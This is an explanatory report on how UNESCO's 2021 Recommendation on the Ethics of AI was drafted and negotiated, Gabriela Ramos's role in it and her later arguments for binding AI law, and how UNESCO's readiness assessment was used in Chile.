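# Gabriela Ramos and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

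## How the Recommendation was written and adopted, and what Ramos did

The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence is a set of standards for governments. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted it on 23 November 2021. It covers the whole life of an AI system, from research to disposal, and is not legally binding. No earlier standard on the ethics of AI had worldwide backing. From mid-2020, Gabriela Ramos, a Mexican economist, ran the part of UNESCO that prepared the text. She left the organisation in 2025. Before she took office, governments had already ordered the Recommendation and a group of experts had written a first version.

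Ramos, born in 1964, studied international relations in Mexico City and public policy at Harvard, and began her career in the Mexican government. From 2000 to 2006 she ran the Mexico centre of the OECD, the Paris-based organisation of mostly rich economies. In 2008 she became chief of staff to its Secretary-General, José Ángel Gurría, and his "sherpa", the official who prepares for leaders' summits, at the G20 and G7. She also led the OECD's work on inclusive growth. In 2019, shortly before she moved to UNESCO, the OECD adopted non-binding principles on AI, from which the G20 then drew its own.

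### What a recommendation asks of a state

UNESCO's member states meet every two years as the General Conference, which adopts the organisation's standards. A Director-General heads the secretariat. Audrey Azoulay, a former French culture minister, held the post in these years. Five sectors, each under an Assistant Director-General, run UNESCO's programmes: education, natural sciences, social and human sciences, culture, and communication and information. The Social and Human Sciences Sector, which already handled bioethics, was responsible for AI ethics.

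A UNESCO convention needs a two-thirds majority in the General Conference and binds the states that ratify it. A recommendation is a form of soft law that needs only a simple majority and no ratification, and no court can enforce it. UNESCO's constitution still requires each state to submit a recommendation to its competent authorities within a year and to report on what it has done. When the General Conference adopted the AI text, Azoulay promised that UNESCO would help its members apply it and "ask them to report regularly", according to UN News (2021). UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) adds that states "should" monitor their own AI policies, "according to their specific conditions". There is no penalty for falling short, and a government can meet its formal duties without changing its policies.

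### From the mandate to a first draft

Azoulay launched the project in 2018. UNESCO's standing commission on the ethics of science and technology (COMEST) published a preliminary study in 2019. That November, the General Conference instructed Azoulay to bring a draft recommendation to its next session in 2021 (Resolution 37, 40th session).

In March 2020 she appointed the Ad Hoc Expert Group, 24 independent specialists from all of UNESCO's world regions. Their terms ran for 24 months, according to Engineering News' *South African professor elected to chair Unesco expert group on AI*, and they chose Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria, as chair. Ruttkamp-Bloem also sat on COMEST (IAEA, 2020), so the drafting stayed close to the commission that had done the preliminary study. As a starting point, the secretariat gave the experts UNESCO's *Toward a Draft Text of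 a Recommendation* (2020), a working document with proposals on substance and structure.

The pandemic kept the group from meeting in person, so it worked online from the end of March to the beginning of May. It produced UNESCO's *First Version of a Draft Text of a Recommendation* (2020), dated 15 May. The draft already has the structure of the final text, with values first, then principles that spell them out, then policy actions for governments. It also contains much of the final text's substance, including the rule that no state should grant an AI system legal personality.

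Public and regional consultations followed over the summer. Ramos first appears in the record on 29 July, when she moderated a meeting of 37 UN bodies on the draft, chaired by Guy Ryder of the International Labour Organization. India Education Diary's *UN System wide consultation on Ethics of AI* quoted her hope that the text would become "an ethical guiding compass to rebuild the rule of law". The UN bodies sent the experts a joint submission written by a drafting group that UNESCO led. The UN System Chief Executives Board's *Input to the UNESCO Ad Hoc Expert Group* lists the UN's human rights office, UNICEF and UN Women among the group's members. The experts met again from 31 August to 4 September, and states received UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* later in September.

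### The negotiation

Forty-eight member states sent comments by the end of 2020, many of them proposing wording, and the secretariat spent January and February 2021 working them into a new draft. Government experts then negotiated online from 26 to 30 April and from 21 to 25 June. The main record of these talks is UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021). About 300 people took part, representing 102 member states and 49 observers. The observers included the United States, which had left UNESCO at the end of 2018.

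Adam Al Mulla of Kuwait, the chair, persuaded the states to discuss only amendments that were very important to a country, concerned the substance and did not weaken the Recommendation. The April session still covered only a small part of the text. Between the April and June sessions, Al Mulla held 12 days of consultations over three weeks, in which 130 experts from 70 countries worked through more than 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs. In June the plenary approved most of the results one paragraph at a time. Most UNESCO members therefore did not work on the detailed wording. This is not unusual at the UN, but it qualifies the description of the Recommendation as negotiated by the whole world.

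UNESCO had 193 member states when the General Conference adopted the text in November 2021. Later accounts often say that 194 states adopted it, but UNESCO reached that number only later. Yonah's *The First Meeting of the Unesco Ad Hoc Expert Group* (2024), a notice about a separate UNESCO text on neurotechnology, gives 194 members for November 2023. The United States had rejoined that July, though it has since announced that it will leave again. It had no vote in 2021, so the country with the largest AI companies was not among the states that adopted the Recommendation.

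### What changed between the drafts

A comparison of the two expert drafts with the adopted text shows some passages hardening and others disappearing.

| Subject | Experts, May 2020 | Experts, September 2020 | Adopted text, November 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innovation (preamble) | Dealing with risks "should not hamper innovation" | Same phrase; research must also rest on human rights | "should not hamper innovation and development" |
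| Limits on use | An AI method should not infringe the text's values to an "excessive" degree | "Excessive" gone; humans make the final choice in life-and-death decisions | Use must not violate human rights; no social scoring or mass surveillance |
| Environment | States assess and reduce AI's footprint | A separate chapter; preference for energy-efficient methods | Where environmental harm is disproportionate, "AI should not be used" |
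| Grounds of equal dignity | Include sexual orientation | Include sexual orientation and gender identity | Neither; the list ends with "any other grounds" |
| International legal framework | States should consider one | States should develop one | None |
| Comparison between states | Feedback on each other's initiatives | UNESCO publishes a comparative index | Shared experience, no index |

The experts wrote the promise not to hamper innovation before Ramos arrived and before any government had commented on a draft. States added only the words "and development". In this case, the record shows that Iran and others wanted an explicit mention of the right to development, which they considered especially important for poorer countries. They settled for references to development in several places, including this one.

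The ban on social scoring (rating people on their behaviour, usually so that an authority can reward or punish them) and mass surveillance is harder to trace. Neither expert draft has it, but UNESCO's *Draft Text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the version that states agreed on 25 June, does. It therefore came in through the written comments, the secretariat's redraft or the negotiation. The rapporteur, Immolatrix Linda Geingos of Namibia, recorded objections by name on many smaller points, but she named no country as supporting or opposing this sentence. Inter Press Service's *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021) pointed out that UNESCO's members include states known to use AI for mass surveillance. The record probably shows no objection from them because the sentence constrains them little. It defines neither practice and uses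 the verb "should", and states apply the whole text voluntarily.

The environmental wording also became tougher at each stage, again with no state on record as its author.

The list of grounds for equal treatment was the most disputed of the passages that were removed. A working group drew up a new list in April, which the plenary rejected but states later accepted during the consultations. UNESCO's rapporteur did not record who had objected to including sexual orientation and gender identity, but she noted that Russia wanted to replace the phrase "gender diversity" in a later paragraph and that the other states refused.

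The loss of the comparative index probably limited what the Recommendation could later achieve more than any other deletion did. Publishing how countries compare is one of the few ways to put pressure on a government that has no legal duty to act, as the OECD's school tests had shown. There is no record of who wanted the index removed, but Russia complained in June that the monitoring section still put too much weight on evaluation, which it did not consider UNESCO's job.

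Russia also requested the best-documented change, which added the words "on a voluntary basis" to the clause that recommends the text to member states. Several delegations thought this went without saying, since a recommendation binds nobody, but they agreed. To some extent, governments accepted firm language because it could not bind them. When they turned to the next clause, on the role of business, they decided not to dilute it much, partly because "voluntary basis" now stood just above it. Earlier, a large majority had refused a request from Russia and Iran to mention domestic legislation in the paragraph on open data, because the Recommendation was non-binding and national law would apply anyway.

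The negotiators removed some of the language of rights. In UNESCO's September draft, people "have the right to be aware" that an algorithm is deciding about them, but in the adopted text they "should be fully informed". Iran and Russia also tried to delete a reference to the precedence of human rights over local customs, but the other states kept it. Human rights groups had worried that ethics might serve as a looser substitute for law. Global Partners Digital (2021), a London-based organisation that works on human rights online, found the spring 2021 draft better than its predecessor but still unclear on how ethics and law related. Some governments shared the concern, and in June they insisted that human rights law come first, with ethical principles as guidance where technology moves fast. The adopted preamble reflects this by weakening the September draft's claim that ethical values can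 "powerfully shape" legal norms to a claim that they "can help develop" them.

### What the adopted text contains

The Recommendation starts from four values: human rights and dignity; a flourishing environment; diversity and inclusiveness; and peaceful, just and interconnected societies. The last draws on ubuntu, a southern African philosophy which holds that a person is a person through other people. The rapporteur explained this when the United Kingdom asked where the paragraph on that value came from.

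The Recommendation develops its values into ten principles that are closer to rules: proportionality and doing no harm; safety and security; fairness and non-discrimination; sustainability; privacy and data protection; human oversight; transparency and explainability; responsibility and accountability; public awareness and literacy; and governance that involves many parties and adapts over time. The text does not rank these principles. When they conflict, as transparency and privacy can, governments are to judge case by case, within the limits of human rights law.

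Most of the Recommendation covers eleven policy areas, and these are its biggest departure from the shorter lists of AI principles that came before it. The areas are ethical impact assessment, governance, data, development and international cooperation, environment, gender, culture, education and research, communication and information, the economy and labour, and health. Some of the requests are specific. Governments should set aside public money for schemes that support women and girls in the digital economy. In health care, humans should always make the final decision on diagnosis and treatment. People should be able to tell whether they are dealing with a machine, and to ask for a human instead.

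The Recommendation does not fix a single definition of AI, on the ground that any definition would have to change with the technology. It describes AI systems loosely, as systems that process data and information "in a way that resembles intelligent behaviour". During the talks, states deleted a word that would have limited the text to technological systems, so that it would cover the widest range. Systems that hardly existed in 2021 clearly fit the description, but legislators cannot take a usable legal definition from it.

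The Recommendation's strongest prohibitions are few. It says that AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance, that humans should not "as a rule" cede life-and-death decisions to them, and that states should not grant them legal personality. Japan accepted the last point but asked the rapporteur to note that the question might be worth reopening one day. States also agreed that public authorities should check whether a system would breach their human rights obligations before adopting it, and should prohibit its use if it would. The text uses "must" mainly where international law already binds governments, and "should" nearly everywhere else.

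### How far Ramos steered it

Ramos ran the sector that carried the draft through about its last 16 months, which included a second round of expert drafting, a rewrite by the secretariat and a negotiation that could have failed. The idea, the mandate and the basic design came from others. Azoulay started the project and picked the experts, the General Conference ordered the text, and Ruttkamp-Bloem's group had settled its structure by May 2020.

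Her influence is most plausible, and hardest to prove, in the second round. A cover note to UNESCO's September 2020 draft credits the Assistant Director-General for Social and Human Sciences, the post she held, with supporting the experts. Two large additions were made that summer. The first was a chapter on gender, a subject she had worked on for years; the May version had only scattered paragraphs on women. The second was UNESCO's promise to develop two assessment tools, one for the readiness of countries and one for the effects of particular AI systems. Both additions fit her interests and the OECD's practice of measuring governments. But UN Women contributed to the UN submission, and the public consultation informed the same revision, so timing alone cannot establish who proposed what.

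The secretariat redrafted the Recommendation in early 2021, and Ramos was responsible for that work. No published document shows which changes were her choices and which came from her staff or from states' comments.

The evidence is firmer for June 2021. Russia wanted the two tools to be available only "upon request" and reserved its position on the paragraphs about them. Al Mulla ruled that it was too late for new amendments. Many delegations argued that such work was part of UNESCO's job, then asked the secretariat to speak. Ramos replied that practical tools and training fell within UNESCO's mandate and that it had done the same for earlier standards, always with interested states. The paragraphs stayed in the text. UNESCO's rapporteur also noted that, after Ramos gave a clarification, the states kept UNESCO's own ethics bodies, including COMEST, in the section on promoting the text, although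 they were cutting most other lists of organisations.

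## What Ramos and her critics think should govern AI

Ramos has defended the Recommendation in articles and interviews since its adoption. In the most recent, she goes beyond its text by calling for binding law. Some of her critics think a voluntary standard is too weak, while another, the US government, has argued that international rules for AI go too far.

### Ramos's case against self-regulation

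Ramos treats AI as a matter for society and government as well as for engineers. An engineer can say whether a system works, but not whether a welfare office should use it or who should answer for its mistakes. GZERO Media's *Protecting science from rising populism is critical, says UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos* reported that, at the Paris Peace Forum in November 2024, she described UNESCO's work as a move "from a technological discussion to a societal one". She wanted people to ask whether AI enhances human rights, whether it discriminates and whether it helps with the environmental transition. Where AI falls short, she said, "we need to invest to change it". She was not arguing against the technology, which she called amazing.

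She made the fullest version of the argument in December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, with Mariana Mazzucato, an economist at University College London. *AI in the Common Interest* declared that "the era of light-touch self-regulation must end." They wrote that China and the United States had accounted for 80% of private AI investment between 2013 and 2021, which left a few private owners with great power over everyone else. Public money had also paid for much of the technology, they argued, so the public had a claim on the rewards and a right to set conditions. They also argued that when governments leave a market alone, taxpayers end up rescuing it, as in the financial crisis of 2008, and that a late rescue might not work with AI because developers are often surprised by what their systems can do.

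The most demanding part of their proposal is that it depends on capable governments. Years of outsourcing have left many public bodies without the skills to judge what they buy, which can let companies set the agenda. Ramos and Mazzucato wanted states to build sensitive systems without relying on private firms, attach conditions to public funding and require large technology companies to be more open. They also wanted rules for governments' own uses of AI, because some public authorities already used facial recognition to monitor political dissent.

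The harms Ramos raises most often are inequality and gender bias. In Research Professional News' *UN science agency proposes strict ethical guidelines*, she spoke of "thousands of examples" of harm caused by neglecting ethics. *The Gender Code* (Cupać, 2025), a study of how international AI texts treat gender, describes one well-documented case, a hiring tool that Amazon abandoned in 2018. The company had trained it on past hiring data dominated by men, and it marked down applications that mentioned women's organisations. Amazon dropped the tool without being forced to by a regulator, so the case is better evidence of the harm than of the need for public intervention.

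The evidence on concentration is also strong. Okolo and Raji report in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) that China and the United States hold about 84% of AI patents and that the United States has almost half of the world's data centres. In Africa, 37% of people use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. But Ramos has qualified her point, writing in the Mail & Guardian's *From code to cooperation* (2025) that the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that foundational AI no longer belonged only to Big Tech. Access to good models has widened since 2022, though a few firms still control the most capable ones.

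### From a shared vision to legislation

Ramos was a candidate to lead UNESCO when she wrote the Mail & Guardian article in June 2025. In it, she presented the Recommendation as "more than a regulation", a shared vision that was already guiding national strategies. By spring 2026 she had left UNESCO, and her tone had changed.

In *Big Tech shouldn’t be writing the rules for AI*, Ramos responded to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic had insisted on safeguards against the use of its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon then designated the company a "supply-chain risk". Ramos objected to the situation more than she sided with the company, arguing that the systems meant to protect the public have failed if a private firm has to insist on basic ethical limits.

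Ramos proposed to begin with public procurement, which accounts for roughly 13% of GDP in OECD countries. Governments could require safety tests and algorithmic transparency in their contracts, and exclude companies that fall short. But she added that "procurement alone is not enough; legislation must follow." She said the law should never grant AI systems legal personhood, so that a human being or an institution is always responsible. It should also prohibit mass surveillance, the extraction of data without consent, and the use of AI for profiling and political manipulation. The Recommendation already rejects legal personality and mass surveillance, but her other proposed bans go further than its few outright prohibitions. Ramos also defended the European Union's AI Act against critics who call it bureaucratic, and against pressure to delay it.

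Her views have therefore moved towards binding law, though perhaps less than the change of tone suggests. She had already called for "sound regulation" in her 2022 article. In 2026 she added a list of things to prohibit and endorsed a particular law. Her role probably explains some of the difference, because an official who needs the cooperation of nearly 200 governments, and later their votes, has good reason to praise a voluntary text that all of them can accept.

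It is less clear whether she has come to see the risks differently. In her spring article she wrote mainly about how governments and companies use AI, and little about dangers that might arise from a model's own capabilities. Later in 2026 she turned to the companies developing the most advanced AI. By then she was a senior fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank that works on advanced AI, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Gabriela Ramos*. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that called for slower AI development and set out a three-part plan for regulating the industry. Within days Arab News ran Ramos's reply, *What Amodei's call for an AI pause gets wrong*. In November she argued in The Business Times against letting large technology companies alone decide which dangers from AI people must accept.

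Ramos has joined the debate about the most capable models, but her theme is still who makes the decisions. Karpf (2026) raised the same question about Amodei's plan in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Amodei's own company was winning the race. Ramos does not want the state to take over from the companies entirely, either. Another of her 2026 articles in Arab News is titled *Governments should govern AI, not own it*.

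### Whether a voluntary standard is enough

Jelena Cupać, a political scientist at the WZB research centre in Berlin, thinks AI governance has to be enforceable. She rates the Recommendation highly on gender, but counts the lack of robust enforcement among the main gaps in the international texts she examined. She argues that general statements about fairness are unlikely to lead to practical measures without detailed instructions.

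The rules on social scoring show what enforcement adds. UNESCO's member states agreed that AI systems "should not" be used for it. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, prohibits certain systems that classify people by their social behaviour, and companies that break the ban can be fined up to 7% of their worldwide turnover. The Act also requires systems it treats as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or policing, to be checked before they reach the market and monitored afterwards. Cupać cautions that how well these provisions work has yet to be evaluated.

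The other binding text is the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and its convention is the first binding international treaty on AI. Though binding, the treaty gives states latitude in how they comply. On equality, for instance, each state "shall adopt or maintain measures", but largely chooses which ones. Few states have signed it. Okolo and Raji counted 16 signatories, and as of July 2025 none came from what they call the Global Majority, the economically marginalised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. Yet Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay had helped negotiate it.

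Ramos's best answer to these critics comes from *Interview with Gabriela Ramos* (2025), published in *Development Cooperation Review*. When major powers are unwilling, she said, "it's an illusion to think you can broker universal, consensual agreements" that are also ambitious. Nobody can force governments to act against their will, she argued, but the reluctant should not be able to block the others. She therefore favours coalitions of willing countries, or "variable geometry", and hopes the rest will join when conditions improve. Her main example was the 70 countries then assessing their readiness for AI with UNESCO's help. One of them, Chile, found gaps in its data protection law through its assessment and, by her account, reformed the law as a result.

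She also prefers not to shame governments. In her work on racism at UNESCO, she refused to document wrongdoing country by country because, she explained, it turns into finger-pointing. She looked instead at whether states had the right laws, the institutions to enforce them and money for education. This approach keeps governments involved, but it gives up public embarrassment as a way to put pressure on them. The states gave up the same kind of pressure when they deleted the comparative index from the Recommendation.

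Her reply is convincing about universal treaties but less so about soft law. A group of willing countries can also sign a binding agreement, as the members of the Council of Europe have done. If 70 countries are ready to act, the critics can ask why those countries should not bind themselves. Ramos conceded part of the point when she said that "maybe we're not yet governing the big global platforms".

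Latin America offers some evidence for both sides. In October 2023, governments in the region adopted the Santiago Declaration, which includes all ten of the Recommendation's principles. This shows the Recommendation's influence, but the declaration is also soft law. The bills that Okolo and Raji describe in Brazil, Chile and Mexico sort AI systems by level of risk, much as the EU's AI Act does. So when legislators in the region draft rules with penalties, they seem to follow the EU's structure, whatever values they may have taken from UNESCO.

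But Okolo and Raji also report criticism that EU-style rules fit badly in countries with different social norms, different economies and less capacity to enforce them. A strict statute that no agency can apply may achieve no more than a recommendation, so the emphasis Ramos and Mazzucato place on public skills is an answer to advocates of hard law. Ana Palacio, a former Spanish foreign minister, suggests something between hard law and a recommendation in *What AI Governance Demands* (2026). She wants a framework based on verification that would be broader than national regulation and more flexible than a classic treaty. UNESCO's Recommendation lacks such verification because it leaves states to monitor themselves.

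### The American objection

In July 2025 the White House complained in *America's AI Action Plan* that too many international bodies, including the UN, had promoted burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct that did not fit American values. That September Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In *AI is already shaping the future*, Dans (2025) compared the plan to "an industrial policy for a new arms race". If AI is a race, any rule that slows American companies helps their Chinese competitors.

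The objection is that rules are costly, take decisions away from elected governments, and carry a cultural agenda. The last complaint applies directly to UNESCO's text, which has a chapter on gender. Cupać cites the Trump administration's efforts to remove references to gender and fairness from AI governance as an example of how quickly progress can be reversed. The complaint about sovereignty also comes from outside the United States, since Russia and Iran pressed for more deference to national law during the 2021 negotiations. It has some force against UNESCO in particular, because each member state has one vote and most members do not build the systems in question, so they would bear little of the cost of restricting them.

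Ramos compared AI to medicines and bridges, which have to meet safety standards before anyone may use them. Palacio makes the same argument in her Project Syndicate article *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026, reprint), where she says nobody would board an aircraft if safety rested solely on the manufacturer's goodwill. Mazzucato, in *Fight to reclaim AI for the public good*, rejects the choice between innovation and regulation and wants public policy to steer markets towards the outcomes a society wants. The comparison with medicines is a good one, but drug testing also delays useful products, which most people accept because they have seen what unsafe drugs do. A drug for one disease is also easier to test than a general-purpose model that people use for thousands of tasks.

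A voluntary text cannot take away a state's sovereignty, but saying so is awkward for UNESCO because it concedes the main point made by advocates of binding law. Ramos's more recent position avoids this difficulty by relying on procurement, legislation and control over market access, which are powers states already have. A government that uses them is exercising its sovereignty. On this view, the main threat to a small country's independence comes from the companies and the powerful states that host them. Schoemaker (2026) argues in *The Politics of Inevitability* that American, Chinese and UN-led models of AI governance are now competing for the allegiance of poorer states, and that this narrows the choices of those with limited capacity. He treats the UN's approach as one of the competing blocs rather than neutral ground.

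### What the text covers well and what it leaves out

Scholars give the Recommendation most credit for its treatment of gender. Cupać compared it with the other main international texts. The OECD's principles mention gender once, in a list of inequalities to reduce, and the G20's principles repeat that line. The G7's 2023 guiding principles and code of conduct, known as the Hiroshima process, do not mention gender. The Recommendation has a whole chapter on it, covering pay gaps, stereotypes, women's part in developing AI and support for their businesses. It is also one of the few texts to consider how gender combines with race or class to produce particular kinds of discrimination. Cupać judges that it leaves less room for interpretation than the OECD and G20 texts.

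The other achievement that scholars mention is the Recommendation's use outside rich countries. Okolo and Raji criticise most AI governance for inviting poorer countries late or not at all, but they note that several have already adopted UNESCO's principles. The Recommendation had an advantage because these countries are members of UNESCO and had a vote on the text, whereas only four belong to the OECD.

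None of the Recommendation's eleven policy areas deals with defence. The text comes closest to discussing weapons in its sentence on life-and-death decisions, where the words "as a rule" allow exceptions. Anthropic and the Pentagon quarrelled over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Recommendation has only a sentence or so on each. It offers governments little guidance on military AI, though UNESCO can fairly answer that its mandate is education, science and culture, and that other UN bodies deal with arms.

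The Recommendation shares the vagueness that Cupać criticises in AI governance generally. It does not define mass surveillance or, unlike the EU's Act, sort systems into levels of risk, so a ministry has to decide for itself whether a given camera network is acceptable. The best defence is that loose terms last longer, as the text's broad description of AI has. National laws can supply the precision, which is presumably one reason Ramos now asks for them.

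The text is dated on advanced AI. States adopted it a year before ChatGPT appeared, and it has no provisions specifically for the developers of the most capable models. The G7 wrote its Hiroshima code for those developers and asks them to identify risks and report incidents. But the code comes from seven rich countries, is also voluntary, and omits the subject on which UNESCO's text is strongest.

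### Where the sides part

Two disagreements remain. One is whether a voluntary standard changes what governments do. Ramos thinks it does, because it gives willing officials a benchmark and a reason to act, and she cites Chile as evidence. Cupać thinks principles without enforcement are too easy to ignore. Settling this would require finding governments that took difficult or expensive steps they would not have taken without the Recommendation.

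The other is whether UNESCO can sustain the work. Helping dozens of countries apply the Recommendation takes staff and money every year, and the United States has announced that it will leave the organisation. Ramos said UNESCO needed more efficient financial tracking, better recruitment and closer cooperation with other agencies. She wanted it to be a "moral compass" for new technologies. In September 2026 its new head, Khaled El-Enany, described a more modest role. According to El Universal's *La UNESCO puede ser un "moderador" en el debate global* (2026), he said UNESCO could be a "moderator" in the global debate on AI.

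## What the two assessment tools do and what they have changed

At the first Global Forum, in Prague in December 2022, UNESCO launched the two tools promised in the Recommendation: a readiness assessment for countries and an ethical impact assessment for individual AI systems. Ramos argues that a voluntary text can change what governments do, and her main evidence is the readiness assessment, especially its use in Chile.

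### How the readiness assessment works

A government can ask for an assessment, or UNESCO's headquarters and field offices can propose one. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) describes the usual steps. UNESCO first seeks support from senior politicians so that ministries will cooperate. It then forms a national team of officials, academics, business people, civil society groups and its own staff. An independent consultant or research organisation carries out most of the assessment. The team meets for training at the start and may hold a workshop halfway through. At the end it presents a draft report to a wider audience for comment.

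The scale depends on funding, and one consultant may have to cover several countries. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation funded the work in Chile under a project that, according to UNESCO, also covered Brazil, Senegal and Morocco.

The questionnaire has five dimensions, which mix statistics with questions about laws and policies.

| Dimension | What it covers | One of its questions |
|---|---|---|
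| Legal | AI rules, data protection, public purchasing, redress | Does the state have a special approval process before it buys an AI system? |
| Social and cultural | Gender gaps, public trust, environment, health, culture | Is there data to train AI systems in indigenous languages? |
| Scientific and educational | Research, skilled people, teaching | How many publications on AI ethics does the country produce per head? |
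| Economic | Jobs, company spending, investment | Does the government have a strategy for AI's effects on the labour market? |
| Technical and infrastructural | Internet access, computing power, official statistics | How far away is the closest data centre? |

The most useful question, which follows almost every item on laws and policies, is whether anyone has assessed if the measure works. If a country has a national AI strategy, the team must also say whether the strategy has a budget and a detailed plan. A government therefore cannot look well prepared just by listing documents. Some of the statistics are weaker. One indicator is the number of "Kaggle grandmasters", the top performers on a data science competition website, per head. In a small country, that figure could change a lot if one person moved abroad.

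The final report describes where the country stands on each dimension and includes a roadmap, written with the government, of institutions to build or strengthen. UNESCO publishes the report online. Governments can have a second assessment later.

UNESCO gives no overall score and says it does not aim to rank countries, though it allows comparisons on particular topics. Ranking countries fairly from the reports would be hard anyway, because teams may leave questions unanswered and may use local data that has no equivalent in other countries.

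Avoiding a ranking probably makes officials more willing to take part. Foresight Consulting (2024), the firm that carried out Chile's assessment, found it hard to get time and insightful answers from busy officials one at a time. When it brought them together and did not call the exercise an evaluation, they were eager to describe their work on AI. The firm joked that this was sometimes true even when they were not using any AI, so the answers gathered this way may be flattering.

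### Chile, from assessment to policy

Chile was the first country to complete the assessment. In June and July 2023 the science ministry and UNESCO held discussions in six regions, each on one theme, such as work, democracy or the environment. More than 300 people took part in person or online. They imagined good and bad versions of Chile in 2050 and worked backwards to identify what the country should do now. People in the north talked about mining and people in the south about environmental damage. Foresight Consulting acknowledged that people who volunteer for such events may not represent the rest of society.

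UNESCO's *Chile Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2023) found good internet access and an active group of AI researchers and companies. Chile had adopted a national AI policy in 2021, with 70 priority actions and about US$32 million in planned public investment. But public spending on research and development was 0.34% of GDP in 2020, low for an OECD country. The law was further behind. The data protection act dated from 1999, defined its terms poorly, set weak penalties and had no single authority to enforce it. No statute covered government purchases of AI, and nobody had to tell citizens when an AI system was in use.

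The report made 20 recommendations, each with a responsible institution and a timetable. It recommended urgent action on two bills already in Congress, on data protection and cybersecurity. It also proposed a body to oversee AI, an updated national policy, ethical standards in public purchasing, and "sandboxes", in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision with some rules relaxed.

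Some of the advice is less strict than one might expect from UNESCO. The report suggested simpler permits for data centres, on the grounds that Chile's clean energy could reduce the AI industry's carbon footprint. It also suggested a working group to study the environmental effects. It gave mass surveillance "without proper consent" as an example of a use that a future AI law might prohibit, although the Recommendation rejects mass surveillance without making an exception for consent.

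On 2 May 2024 Chile's government presented an updated AI policy and an AI bill, with Azoulay in the audience. UNESCO (2024) announced that the country had acted on its recommendations. Congress has also passed the data protection law, so three of the main recommendations have had results, at least on paper.

### Would Chile have done it anyway?

In her 2025 interview, Ramos credited the assessment with the data protection reform. UNESCO's own report does not support this very well. It says that the bill was already in its final stages in Congress and would close the gaps, and that Chile had international commitments to update the law. Its list of the old act's faults cites reviews that others had written years earlier, one of them in 2016. The assessment did not discover the problem or start the reform, though it may have added some pressure at the end.

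The new law has not taken effect either, though it was due to on 1 December 2026. The agency that will enforce it was supposed to be operating by June, but in August Marusic's *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* (2026) reported that it did not yet exist and that associations of large companies wanted a delay. In November Congress postponed the law to October 2027, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). According to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026), the postponement was meant to give companies and public bodies more time to prepare without changing their eventual duties.

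UNESCO has a better claim to credit for the updated AI policy. The science minister, Aisén Etcheverry, said that her ministry had used the assessment's results, which had been key to identifying gaps in governance. But the ministry already wanted a new policy, and Foresight Consulting, which had worked on the assessment, called it "a complementary exercise". The firm had no obvious reason to play down the assessment's importance, so its description is fairly strong evidence. The policy would probably have been updated without UNESCO, but with less consultation and perhaps less about ethics.

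The AI bill has several sources. Members of Congress had introduced one bill in April 2023, before the consultation began. The government's bill entered Congress on 7 May 2024, according to Poder Judicial's *Informe de proyecto de ley que “Regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial”* (2024), and the Chamber of Deputies later merged the two and sent the result to the Senate. CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* reports that the EU's AI Act inspired the bill, which includes fines for violations. The bill also bans social scoring, but the EU's Act and the Recommendation both reject that practice, so the ban does not show which of them the drafters followed.

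The bill's future is uncertain. Three professors at the Catholic University of Chile, Amunátegui, Aránguiz and Jara (2025), criticised its design in *Ley de inteligencia artificial* before a new president, José Antonio Kast, took office. His science minister, Ximena Lincolao, considers the bill inconsistent and too focused on risks and prohibitions. In August 2026 the government planned to replace the whole text with one influenced by the United States and Singapore, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). In September, Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) reported experts' warnings that the challenge would be to cut bureaucracy without leaving rights unprotected. But the government did not submit its version in time, and in November a Senate committee unanimously approved the existing bill in principle,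 with 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments.

In the assessment, experts had already listed the four-year presidential term among the obstacles in 2023, because it makes long-term policy difficult. Foresight Consulting had praised Chile's AI strategy for surviving one change of governing coalition, which it attributed to broad public participation, and the bill now has to survive a similar change.

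Advice that nobody in Chile was already following would be a better measure of UNESCO's influence. Foresight Consulting mentions a working group on AI and culture as a new idea from the consultation. The report also proposed AI strategies for municipalities, which have few precedents anywhere. If Chile carries out proposals like these, UNESCO can claim more credit than it can for a data bill that was nearly finished.

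Chile is also an unusual case, because ECLAC's *Latin American Artificial Intelligence Index (ILIA) Reconfirms Chile, Brazil and Uruguay* (2024) placed it among the three leaders of the 19 countries measured. An assessment could make a bigger difference in a country with no AI policy, where little else is happening, or no difference if the government has no staff to act on the advice.

### Judging a single AI system

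The ethical impact assessment is a questionnaire, mainly for public bodies considering buying an AI system. They should start it before the purchase, when they can still set conditions or decide not to buy. RAI Toolkit's *UNESCO Ethical Impact Assessment tool* says that ethical goals should inform technology "in an ex-ante manner" (in advance). The assessment opens with scoping questions about the system and its purpose, followed by questions that apply the Recommendation's principles to that system. UNESCO presents the questionnaire to the national team at the last workshop of a readiness assessment, so that the team can discuss whether to adopt it.

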